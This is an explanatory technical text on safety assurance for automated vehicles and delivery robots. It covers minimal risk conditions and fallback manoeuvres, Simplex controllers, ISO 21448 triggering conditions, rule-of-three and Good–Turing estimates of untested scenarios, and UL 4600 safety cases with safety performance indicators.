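SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to. At level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), which the 2021 edition describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

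The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) points out that J3016 has no criteria for judging whether an MRC is acceptable. The consortium divides MRCs into "park vehicle", in which the vehicle leaves the traffic lane, and "stop-in-path", in which it makes a controlled stop where it is travelling. It prefers parking but accepts a stop in the path when, for example, an axle breaks, the road floods or heavy traffic keeps the vehicle from reaching the roadside before its backup battery runs low.

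A worse failure can leave the automated driving system unable to perform any fallback. The vehicle then relies on what J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy, a separate vehicle function that brings it to a stop. The consortium's example is a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. The consortium also recommends that a stopped vehicle stay stationary without electrical power, so the old rule about switching off still applies at the end of the manoeuvre.

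A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society identifies a circularity in J3016. If an MRC is whatever stop a system can currently manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves one. It would therefore qualify as level 4, although stopping in the lane when a human fails to take over is typical of level 3. To avoid this, the commentary proposes two terms. The "attainable" MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach with its current driving system. The "expected" MRC is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of weaknesses in the driving system.

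If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the expected MRC and the attainable stop are both in the lane, because no driving system could move the car. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may still have to stop in its lane, but the expected MRC is on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed to reach it. The commentary concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Distinguishing the expected MRC from the attainable stop is still useful in a safety case, because a developer who records only the attainable stop can make a limitation caused by a missing backup sensor look like one caused by the road.

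Standards also differ on whether an MRC is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues explain that a draft of ISO 21448 treated the two as the same, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps them apart. Keeping them apart is more sensible, because the least risky stop available may still be too risky to accept. For example, robotaxis that stop in traffic lanes have blocked ambulances. The UN rules of 2026 use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

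### Choosing among several stops

If no single kind of stop is acceptable everywhere, a vehicle needs several and a way to choose among them. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of MRCs to match the different ways a system can degrade. For example, a vehicle that has lost one camera might still reach a car park, while one that has lost its steering can only brake. They reason that a developer can limit a safety case to certain conditions, the operational design domain (ODD), only if the vehicle has a way to remain within them, and that the MRC is part of that strategy.

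According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether an MRC is acceptable by how often the vehicle resorts to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. In the simplest model, these multiply:

risk per operating hour = stops per hour × risk per minute stopped × minutes until resolved

Suppose a delivery robot loses power once in 10,000 operating hours and spends 2 per cent of its time in roads. If the failures are spread evenly, a robot will stop in a road once in 500,000 hours. A fleet of 20 robots working ten hours a day would have one such stop in about seven years. But rolling down a kerb ramp jolts the battery, so failures may be more common in the road. If power loss is ten times as likely there, the fleet will have a stop in the road about every eight months. The risk from each stop also grows in proportion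 to the time until someone removes the robot, so taking 20 minutes instead of five quadruples it.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard numbered ISO 23793-1, classifies the manoeuvres that bring a car to an MRC. These minimal risk manoeuvres come in three types, which *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026) summarises as follows:

- Type 1, the straight stop: the car only brakes.
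- Type 2, the in-lane stop: the car brakes and steers to stay in its lane.
- Type 3, the road-shoulder stop: the car changes lane to leave the traffic.

The car should stop on the shoulder rather than in its lane if possible, and should generally not switch to a more complex manoeuvre once it has started a simpler one. It should stop in the safest achievable way, even if that is not the quickest, and may break a traffic rule if that reduces the risk. Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system cannot return to normal operation automatically.

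The first part of the ISO standard sets requirements and tests for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. One test checks the basic manoeuvre, and another checks that a human can take over while it is under way. The standard does not cover how the car detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre, because there are too many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A car could therefore pass both tests and still drive into a flood without starting a manoeuvre. Developers have to supply the argument for detection and the decision to start, and their known unknowns matter most there.

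### What the car must see while it stops

A stop takes longer and covers more road than the word "fallback" might suggest. Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, that needs 0.2 s to detect a fault and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

distance = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 4 + 50 = 54 m

time = 0.2 + 20 / 4 = 5.2 s

Faster detection would not help much here, because 50 of the 54 m come from braking. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 104 m and the time to just over 10 s.

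The car therefore needs trustworthy sensing of the next 54 m when its sensors may be what has failed. It cannot rely on the last good sensor data, because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover almost 8 m in 5.2 s, enough to cross two traffic lanes. The steering also has to keep working. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so if it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it leaves the lane after 1.7 s, long before it has stopped. ISO 26262 calls the period between the first reaction to a fault and the safe state "emergency operation". During that period, even a car whose final response is to stop has to be fail-operational in the looser sense.

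*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System*, from Keio University, examines how sensor failures make the fallback maneuver more dangerous. If the cameras that see lane markings fail, the car may be unable to change lanes or even stay in its own. The paper's strategy places virtual objects in the areas the car can no longer see, so that it plans as if traffic might be there. This reduced the risk of collision in three simulated motorway scenarios. However, the study assumes that a failed sensor supplies no data, so it does not cover a sensor that reports a clear road when somebody is standing in it.

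### A simple controller in reserve

A related problem is that the software that normally drives a machine may be too complex to verify fully. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s to address this. A complex controller does the normal work, and a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly stands ready to take over. A monitor selects which one controls the machine.

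The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. If the simple controller can brake at no more than 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop. The monitor must therefore act while the clear road ahead is at least 50 m plus the distance the car covers during the switch. Engineers can calculate such limits without understanding how the complex controller selects its actions. But they must know that the car's estimates of its position, its speed and the location of obstacles are correct, because the monitor uses them too.

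Safe Halt, an emergency stopping system from a German research project, has a similar design. Stolte and colleagues describe how the main driving software continually prepares an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path and uses a separate obstacle detector to adjust its speed. The main software is fail-unsafe on its own (o(f) = −1), but the vehicle as a whole can still be fail-safe (o(f) = 0).

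The separation is incomplete, however, because the main software still chooses the path. If it has misclassified a cycle lane as a hard shoulder, Safe Halt will stop in the cycle lane. The switch also depends on the reported health of the subsystems, and a subsystem reported as healthy can still produce wrong output with high confidence. Standards do not settle how separate the fallback should be. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO/TR 4804 assigns the manoeuvre to the driving system itself, while ISO 21448 does not specify who or what performs it.

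The Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, expects evidence about fallback manoeuvres to be a vital part of the safety case for a vehicle without a human safety driver. It notes that these manoeuvres can replace the safety driver in responding to system failures and to conditions outside the ODD. They do not replace the driver in correcting the driving system's mistakes during normal operation, so the safety case needs a separate argument for that task.

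### The way out of a stop

Most descriptions of a fallback end when the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin looked at what happens next for privately owned cars. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls, and find that regulations give almost no detail on how to end the stop. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved.

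A remote operator may have only poor choices. Suppose a car with a fault has stopped in a motorway lane. Leaving it there is dangerous, but if the operator moves it towards the shoulder, the connection could drop halfway, the fault could make the car swerve, or drivers who expected it to stay put could hit it. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons in brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. Their most useful suggestion is that developers should consider leaving a stretch of road out of the ODD if the vehicle could not make an acceptable stop there, even if it can normally drive that stretch well.

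### A fallback record for the delivery robot

A fallback record should state what triggers the response, what detects the trigger, how much time is available, what the machine does and where it ends up. It should also list the functions the response depends on, the conditions in which it is unsafe and the way out. The delivery robot needs one record for the pavement and another for the road:

| Field | On the pavement | In mid-crossing |
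|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The sensors do not find a kerb that the map places 2 m ahead, or a sensor fails. | The sensors lose the far kerb, or the depth sensor or main computer fails. |
| Detector | A monitor on a separate processor, which compares kerb readings with the map and checks that new sensor data keep arriving. | The same monitor. |
| Time budget | 0.2 s to detect and 0.4 s to brake. | 0.2 s to detect and switch controllers; at most 4.7 s to cross the whole road. |
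| Manoeuvre | Brake in a straight line. | Continue at 1.5 m/s along the line stored before setting off. Stop if the range sensor detects an obstacle within 1 m, and continue when it has gone. |
| End state | Stationary about 1.4 m before the kerb, with the spring brake on. | Stationary on the far pavement, clear of the ramp, with the spring brake on. |
| Depends on | Brakes, monitor, correct position on the map. | Battery, drive motors, wheel sensors, simple controller, front range sensor. |
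| Unsafe when | The robot blocks the approach to a kerb ramp. | The far ramp is blocked, the stored kerb position is wrong, an emergency vehicle is approaching, or the robot has lost drive power. |
| Way out | A remote operator confirms that the cause is gone, or staff collect the robot. | The same once the robot is off the road. If it is stuck in the road, staff reach it within five minutes. |

A robot that stops 1.4 m before the kerb can block access to a ramp, the problem Ackerman reported in Pittsburgh. The developers could prevent this by mapping a waiting place beside each ramp and having the robot check for both kerbs from there. If the check failed, the robot would already be in a suitable place to wait.

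While crossing, the robot uses a small Simplex arrangement. The robot located both kerbs before it set off, so the simple controller only has to follow the stored line by counting wheel turns. The developers can test how accurately it does this. If the robot is 60 cm wide and the ramp 1.2 m wide, the robot has 30 cm to spare on each side. A heading error of 2 degrees would put it 24 cm off course after 7 m, and it would still reach the ramp. An error of 3 degrees would put it 37 cm off course, and one wheel would hit the kerb. The controller also needs the front range sensor, which the developers would have to add.

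The trigger should influence the robot's choice of response. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* reports that the industry needs to consider the triggering event when selecting the stop with the lowest overall risk. If the robot loses sight of the far kerb, it can continue on the stored line, but if a siren sounds, it may have to wait or leave the road by the nearer side. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2025 case in which a delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. The invented robot has no microphone and no way to recognise an emergency vehicle, so its developers should record this as another known unknown.

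If the battery connection breaks in mid-crossing, the robot can no longer drive off the road, and a passer-by cannot push it off because the spring brake grips the wheels. A release handle on the outside would help, but it would also make the robot easier to steal. The developers could add a second battery just large enough for one crossing, which would deal with a broken connection but not with a jammed wheel. On a quiet side road where drivers can see a stopped robot in good time, they might accept the remaining risk. If the crossing is just after a blind bend, they should leave that crossing out of the ODD.

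## Estimating the conditions nobody has seen yet

ISO 26262 deals only with faults and assumes that a vehicle working as intended is safe. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as a delivery robot that cannot detect a flooded kerb. ISO first published it as a specification, *Road vehicles* (2019). The full standard (ISO, 2022) extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release. It applies only to mass-produced road vehicles, but developers of pavement robots can borrow the method.

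### From a weakness to an accident

The standard traces an accident back to a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in what the designers specified or in what the machine can do. For example, the delivery robot's depth sensor cannot measure through water. This leads to hazardous behaviour only when the robot meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes even a fault-free system behave hazardously. Here the condition is standing water over a kerb, and the hazardous behaviour is rolling on as if the pavement continued. Somebody gets hurt only if there is also a danger nearby, such as a passing cyclist, and nobody reacts in time.

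In an example from ISO, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is whatever caused the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend, and the insufficiency is the system's poor classification. Developers need to record both because they can usually repair only the insufficiency, for example by fitting a better sensor.

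Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the SOTIF standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" depend on that term. They propose returning to the general definition of a hazard, which does not mention behaviour, and defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Without an agreed definition, two companies could both follow the standard and count different events as hazardous behaviour.

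### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a rain-wet kerb, which the robot locates reliably | Area 2: a flooded kerb |
| Unknown | Area 4: a person on stilts, whom the robot would avoid although nobody has considered one | Area 3: the flooded kerb, until somebody reviewed the test log and noticed that it contained no standing water |

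Analysis and testing move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. Developers search systematically for weaknesses and the conditions that could expose them, and they drive the vehicle on real roads to find any they missed. Discovery alone does not make the machine safer. After the log review, the robot was still just as likely to roll off a flooded kerb. Developers can move the scenario to Area 1 by changing the design and showing that the change works. They can also restrict the operational design domain (ODD) so that the robot should no longer meet the condition.

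Scenarios can also become hazardous over time. A software update can make a previously safe response unsafe, and a new kind of electric scooter can create hazards that did not exist when the developers did their analysis. But a better depth sensor may make some unknown scenarios harmless without anyone learning that they existed.

### What goes on record

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the standard clause by clause. For a known hazardous scenario, its requirements amount to a record of:

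- the hazardous behaviour and the harm it could cause
- the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk the developers will accept
- the insufficiency and the triggering condition that exposes it
- a judgement on whether the machine's response to that condition is acceptable
- any change to the design or to the permitted operating conditions
- the test method, the reason for choosing it and the result that counts as a pass
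- the test results and the risk that remains.

The robot's existing record of the flooded kerb contains much of this, but it has no acceptance criterion and no estimate of how often a robot will meet the condition. Putze and colleagues note that the standard treats this frequency, which it calls "occurrence", as a separate factor in the risk. Once the developers have it, they can work out how often to expect the hazardous behaviour:

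events per year = crossings per year × occurrence × chance of a late detection when the condition is present

Suppose the fleet of 20 robots makes 1,000 crossings a day, and one in 20,000 has a kerb that has flooded in dry weather. If the hose test supports a late-detection rate below 1 in 300, the result is:

365,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/300 ≈ 0.06 events per year

That is at most about one late detection at a flooded kerb in 16 years. The occurrence rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because the developers would have to infer it from reports of blocked drains and burst pipes, which people file for other reasons and often do not file at all.

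An unknown scenario has no such record, because nobody can name its triggering condition. Developers have to argue that all the unknown hazardous scenarios together pose an acceptably low risk. Burton and McDermid (2023) write in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for this. It does list general principles, such as being at least as safe as an existing system. Betschinske and colleagues describe a worked example from one of the standard's annexes, in which an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. For the delivery robot, the developers might accept one unplanned entry into the road per 10,000 operating hours, counting known and unknown causes together.

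### Three divided by n

The developers then need a test that could show the robot meets this criterion. Suppose unplanned entries happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If a given rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, the developers can reject that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate they cannot reject is:

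e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a fleet has to operate for 30,000 hours without an event to support a rate below one event in 10,000 hours. Twenty robots working ten hours a day would need 150 days to reach that total. The rule gives an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial with reliability R, the chance of completing it without a death, and solved for the number of miles n at confidence C:

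n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Robotaxi companies now run far more than 100 cars, which shortens the wait but not the distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for less severe events and for harder questions:

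| Miles needed, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no events, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show that the rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

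The last row also assumes that the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure by driving, but deaths are not, at least before a company puts cars into service. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of test driving and found that all of them had substantial gaps and none could entirely replace driving on real roads.

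Each event lengthens the required test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, use a slightly higher death rate of one per 85 million miles. Their test requires 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one event and 6.3 after two. The 6.3 multiplier is why two late detections in 2,000 dry or rain-wet approaches supported a rate just below 1 in 300 for the delivery robot.

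### The share of encounters that will be new

The rule of three can limit the rate of bad events, but it cannot tell developers whether their list of conditions is nearly complete. Biologists had a similar problem with animals they had not yet caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the numbers of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen ones. I. J. Good later turned an idea of Alan Turing's into an estimate that needs only two numbers:

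chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of recorded encounters and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. Suppose the delivery robots have logged 10,000 crossings, and the developers have sorted them into types such as "van parked across the far ramp". If 40 types appear only once, about 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent, of future crossings will be of a type not yet in the log. At 1,000 crossings a day, that is about four a day at first.

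To see why this works, imagine shuffling the log and looking at the last crossing. Its type would have been new to the developers only if no other crossing in the log shared it. That is true of 40 of the 10,000 crossings, so the chance is 0.4 per cent. The next real crossing should have about the same chance of being a new type if it comes from the same streets.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large n, but *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that it is unstable for small samples. Another 10,000 crossings on the same streets might have produced 30 or 50 single sightings instead of 40, which would change the estimate only to 0.3 or 0.5 per cent. But if the estimate came from four single sightings in 1,000 crossings, chance could easily halve or double it.

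### When the software or the world changes

Both methods treat the record as a random sample of what the machine will meet in service. Scenarios that engineers chose for their difficulty are not a random sample, however many of them the robot passes. For example, the hose test can show how often the robot misses a flooded kerb, but not how often kerbs flood.

The rule of three also assumes that the software stays the same. A bug fix can introduce a new bug, so Koopman and colleagues argue that a case based on field testing alone has to restart the count after every fix. If the delivery robot's developers release an update every two weeks, no version accumulates more than 2,800 fleet hours. They could then claim only that the rate is below one event in about 930 hours, a bound more than ten times the rate their criterion allows. To carry hours over from an earlier version, they would need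 an engineering analysis showing that the update could not affect how the robot crosses roads.

An update affects the Good–Turing estimate less directly, because the number of puddles in town does not depend on the software version. But if the robot's own perception software sorts the crossings into types, a new version may sort them differently. The new version also may not be safe on a type that the old one handled well.

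Conditions also change over the year, and a 150-day test that starts in April ends in August, before the leaves fall. All 20 robots work in the same town, so a storm that floods the streets reaches them all on the same afternoon. Koopman and colleagues list other surprises that can affect a whole fleet at once, such as Halloween costumes and clock changes. The 30,000 hours therefore contain much less independent evidence than the formula assumes. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that assuming a constant rate and independent events can still be a useful approximation. A safety case that relies on this approximation should state both assumptions, along with the dates, places and software versions behind the data.

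### How finely to sort

Someone also has to decide what counts as a type, and the Good–Turing estimate for the same streets depends on that choice. If the developers label every crossing either "clear" or "blocked", they will soon have seen both types many times, and the estimate will be zero. If they include the exact time and the colour of every parked car in the label, each crossing will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent.

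Two recent studies show the size of this effect on real data, although neither uses logs from a fleet of automated vehicles. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, worked with drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort three-second traffic scenes into categories, and repeated this with different numbers of categories. They then simulated how many scenes a dataset would need for 95 per cent confidence that it included every known category and one new category of a given rarity:

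| Categories in use | New category: 1 in 1,000 scenes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Their training data held 9,841 scenes. According to the first column, that is more than enough for 64 categories but only about a third of what 128 would require. Finer sorting creates rarer categories, and the dataset has to be large enough to include them all. In the last column, the number of categories hardly matters because the new category is so rare that it largely determines the required size. That size is close to 300,000 scenes, which again follows from the rule of three (3 divided by 1/100,000).

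These figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also balanced the data to make lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally common, so the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the Good–Turing idea from types nobody has seen to types with too few examples to trust. They tested it on wearable motion sensors and hospital records. In one set of sensor data, they divided 14 activities, such as walking, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, which produced 78 types. An even finer division put about 95 per cent of the data in types with fewer than five examples. A fine enough division would produce a similar figure for almost any dataset, so the figure is not alarming in itself. It also leaves out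 types that never appeared in the data, because they calculated it from observed frequencies.

A completeness figure therefore means little without the sorting rules, which the developers should set before they look at the results. A sensible rule for the delivery robot would separate two crossings only if the difference could change what the robot senses or how it should act. Water depth would count, but the colour of a parked car probably would not, unless the car was the same grey as the kerb. Applying this rule still depends on which differences the developers already suspect matter, so before the log review they might have filed a flooded kerb under "wet".

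A perfect coverage score can mislead in the same way. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports an experiment with more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in ten categories, which shows that 100 per cent coverage is possible under certain conditions. It leaves the completeness of the underlying data to future work. Zhao and colleagues add that even full coverage does not show how likely the vehicle is to crash.

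Severity is also missing from f₁, since a child in a dinosaur costume and an open manhole each add one to the count. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its consequences. This is useful for types with a few examples, but nobody can weight a danger that nobody has imagined. The rule of three can be applied to serious events alone, but they are so rare that the test becomes very long.

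### A long tail of surprises

The benefit of fixing each surprise as it appears depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Suppose a robot meets a dangerous surprise about once in 100 hours in each of two towns. The first town has ten kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million hours.

After 5,000 hours, the developers in both towns have logged about 50 surprises. In the first town, they have very probably seen all ten kinds, and the surprises stop once they fix them. In the second town, the 50 surprises are almost certainly all different. Fixing all 50 removes 0.05 per cent of the danger, so the robot still meets a surprise about once every 100 hours.

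In the second town, very rare kinds of event make up much of the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Koopman and colleagues expect automated vehicles to face a heavy tail too. If they are right, fixing each failure as it is observed may barely improve safety. Simulation lets developers test a rare event without waiting for it to happen, but only if they already know which event to simulate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) goes further and suggests that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be too expensive to be feasible.

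Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large, older IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. They conclude that fixing such faults may do little for safety. But such faults can add up in a large fleet. If 1,000 vehicles shared 1,000 of them, the fleet would have about 200 failures per year of operation. This is only an analogy, because faults in IBM's software may not be distributed like unexpected situations on a street.

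One reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a condition can be new to the developers without being difficult for the machine. A robot that keeps its distance from anything moving does not have to recognise a dinosaur costume. Koopman and colleagues allow for this by counting a rare situation as an edge case only if it needs special design work. Odd sights on streets could therefore have a heavy tail, while those that cause accidents have a much lighter one.

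Developers can look for a heavy tail in their logs by tracking the Good–Turing estimate as the data grow. After 5,000 hours, almost no type of surprise would have appeared exactly once in the first town, while nearly all 50 would have in the second. If the delivery robot's estimate falls from 0.4 per cent at 10,000 crossings to 0.1 per cent at 40,000, the list of types is getting closer to complete. If it is still 0.35 per cent at 40,000, the developers should expect new types for as long as the robots operate.

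### Planning for what the list will miss

Burton and McDermid conclude that some unknown triggering conditions will always remain in complex systems. They criticise ISO 21448 for concentrating on making these conditions unlikely, and want developers to build systems that can also cope with unforeseen ones. For the delivery robot, that means a fallback that responds to symptoms, such as a kerb that isn't where the map places it.

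The Good–Turing estimate indicates how often that fallback will be needed. Four crossings of a new type each day make about 1,460 a year. Suppose one in 50 of these, or about 29 a year, would send the robot into the road unexpectedly. A runtime monitor that detects nine out of ten would miss about three a year, and one that detects 99 out of 100 would miss about one every three and a half years. The fleet works 73,000 hours a year, so the criterion of one unplanned entry per 10,000 hours allows about seven a year. Either monitor would meet it if the one-in-50 guess is right and entries in known conditions do not push the total over the limit. If the true figure is one in ten, the weaker monitor would miss about 15 a year and fail the criterion. Once the robots are in service, a safety performance indicator could count the actual entries.

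The monitor's success rate needs evidence too, and testing it in conditions its designers already know about will overstate that rate. One remedy is for a separate team to collect strange crossings, such as a kerb under a fallen banner or a ramp covered in foam, and keep them secret from the people who build the monitor. Each crossing is a surprise only once, so the team has to keep finding new ones.

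## What UL 4600 asks for and what developers publish

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for machines that move without human supervision, while ISO 21448 covers one source of danger in mass-produced road vehicles. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists self-driving cars, mining and farm vehicles, and lightweight drones among these machines. The standards body Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, two years after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

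UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk for the vehicle, and it does not require any particular sensor or design. "We're standardizing the safety case," its primary author, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes definitions from UL 4600 under which a product is safe if the risk left after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer therefore chooses the acceptable level of risk and has to argue for it. One delivery-robot company could accept one unplanned entry into the road per 10,000 operating hours and a rival could accept ten, and both could conform if they defended their choices. Outsiders can learn little about a robot's safety from its conformance unless they can also see the level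 its developer chose.

### How the prompt lists work

Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements" for the developer to consider. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" items. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

Each prompt has one of five labels: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The prompt about measuring a company's safety culture, for example, is labelled "highly recommended".

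The labels differ in strength, but developers should consider every prompt, according to the scope of the third edition, UL (2023). They don't have to make the machine handle every one. If a topic does not apply to the product, the safety case can leave it out, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. For example, the safety case for a delivery robot with no seats doesn't need to address passengers stepping out into traffic. If the topic does apply but the machine cannot handle it, the developers can exclude that condition from the operational design domain (ODD), but they then have to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk.

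UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add prompts of their own. Developers of pavement robots would probably have to add more than most. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) had extensive lists for light road vehicles but did not specifically try to provide them for other machines. A list written for cars could miss hazards such as a blocked kerb ramp.

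Even an incomplete list is useful, because another team may have already met a condition that is an unknown unknown to a new team. Reading the list makes that condition a known unknown for the new team, which might otherwise discover it through an accident.

### Leaving out snow

UL illustrates the duty to justify an exclusion with a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Snow still belongs in the safety case because unforecast snow can start to fall during a trip. In the example, the developers argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. They also present evidence that snow is rare enough there for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable.

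The delivery robot's developers could treat standing water in the same way, but they would still have to show that the robot notices a flooded kerb. In another of UL's examples, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings by leaving them off the map, but also has to argue that it will quickly identify roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving.

Excluded conditions often affect a whole fleet at once, which an argument from rarity can also obscure. Suppose unexpected snow stops 100 vehicles in their lanes once every two years. That averages 50 stops a year, or about one a week, which a city might tolerate, but all 100 would happen on the same afternoon, when ambulances are already having trouble getting through. The safety case should therefore give the number of simultaneous stops as well as the yearly average.

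UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, uses a truck with mud on a sensor as an example of degraded operation. The safety case should explain how perception, braking, steering and the fallback respond, and what timing the developers have assumed. It should also give the residual risk and the evidence for that response. The delivery robot's fallback record has much the same entries. A safety case for a whole fleet will cover thousands of such questions.

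UL 4600 does not cover how well people supervise or control a machine. If a car is supposed to give a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether the car gives the full ten seconds but not whether ten seconds is enough. It also covers whether a vehicle responds properly to a remote operator's commands, but not whether remote operation is safe overall. The delivery robot's developers rely on a remote operator to confirm from a camera image that the cause of a stop has gone, so they would need evidence from elsewhere that the operator can judge this reliably.

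### One risk at a time, or all together

UL 4600 asks whether the risk of the whole product is acceptable, and it highly recommends adding the individual risks together. Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the delivery robot has 40 hazards, and each causes one serious injury per million operating hours. The fleet works 73,000 hours a year, so any one hazard would injure somebody about once in 14 years, which might seem acceptable. Together, the 40 hazards would cause about three serious injuries a year.

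By contrast, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems, calls for explicit acceptance criteria "for each known source of harm", as quoted in Waymo's 2023 paper on its safety case. A criterion for each hazard shows engineers which part of the design needs work, but somebody still has to add up the results. The draft wording also gives developers nothing to measure for unknown sources of harm.

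Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, propose using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together. In their account, UL 4600 supplies the structure of claims and evidence, and covers infrastructure and company processes as well as the vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 focuses on designing and testing the driving system, with risk criteria and validation metrics. Both also cover the period after launch. ISO/TS 5083 stresses monitoring, and UL 4600 requires a particular kind of measurement for it.

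### A metric, a threshold and a claim

That measurement is the safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The metric has to be measured, not calculated from theory. If it crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise their argument.

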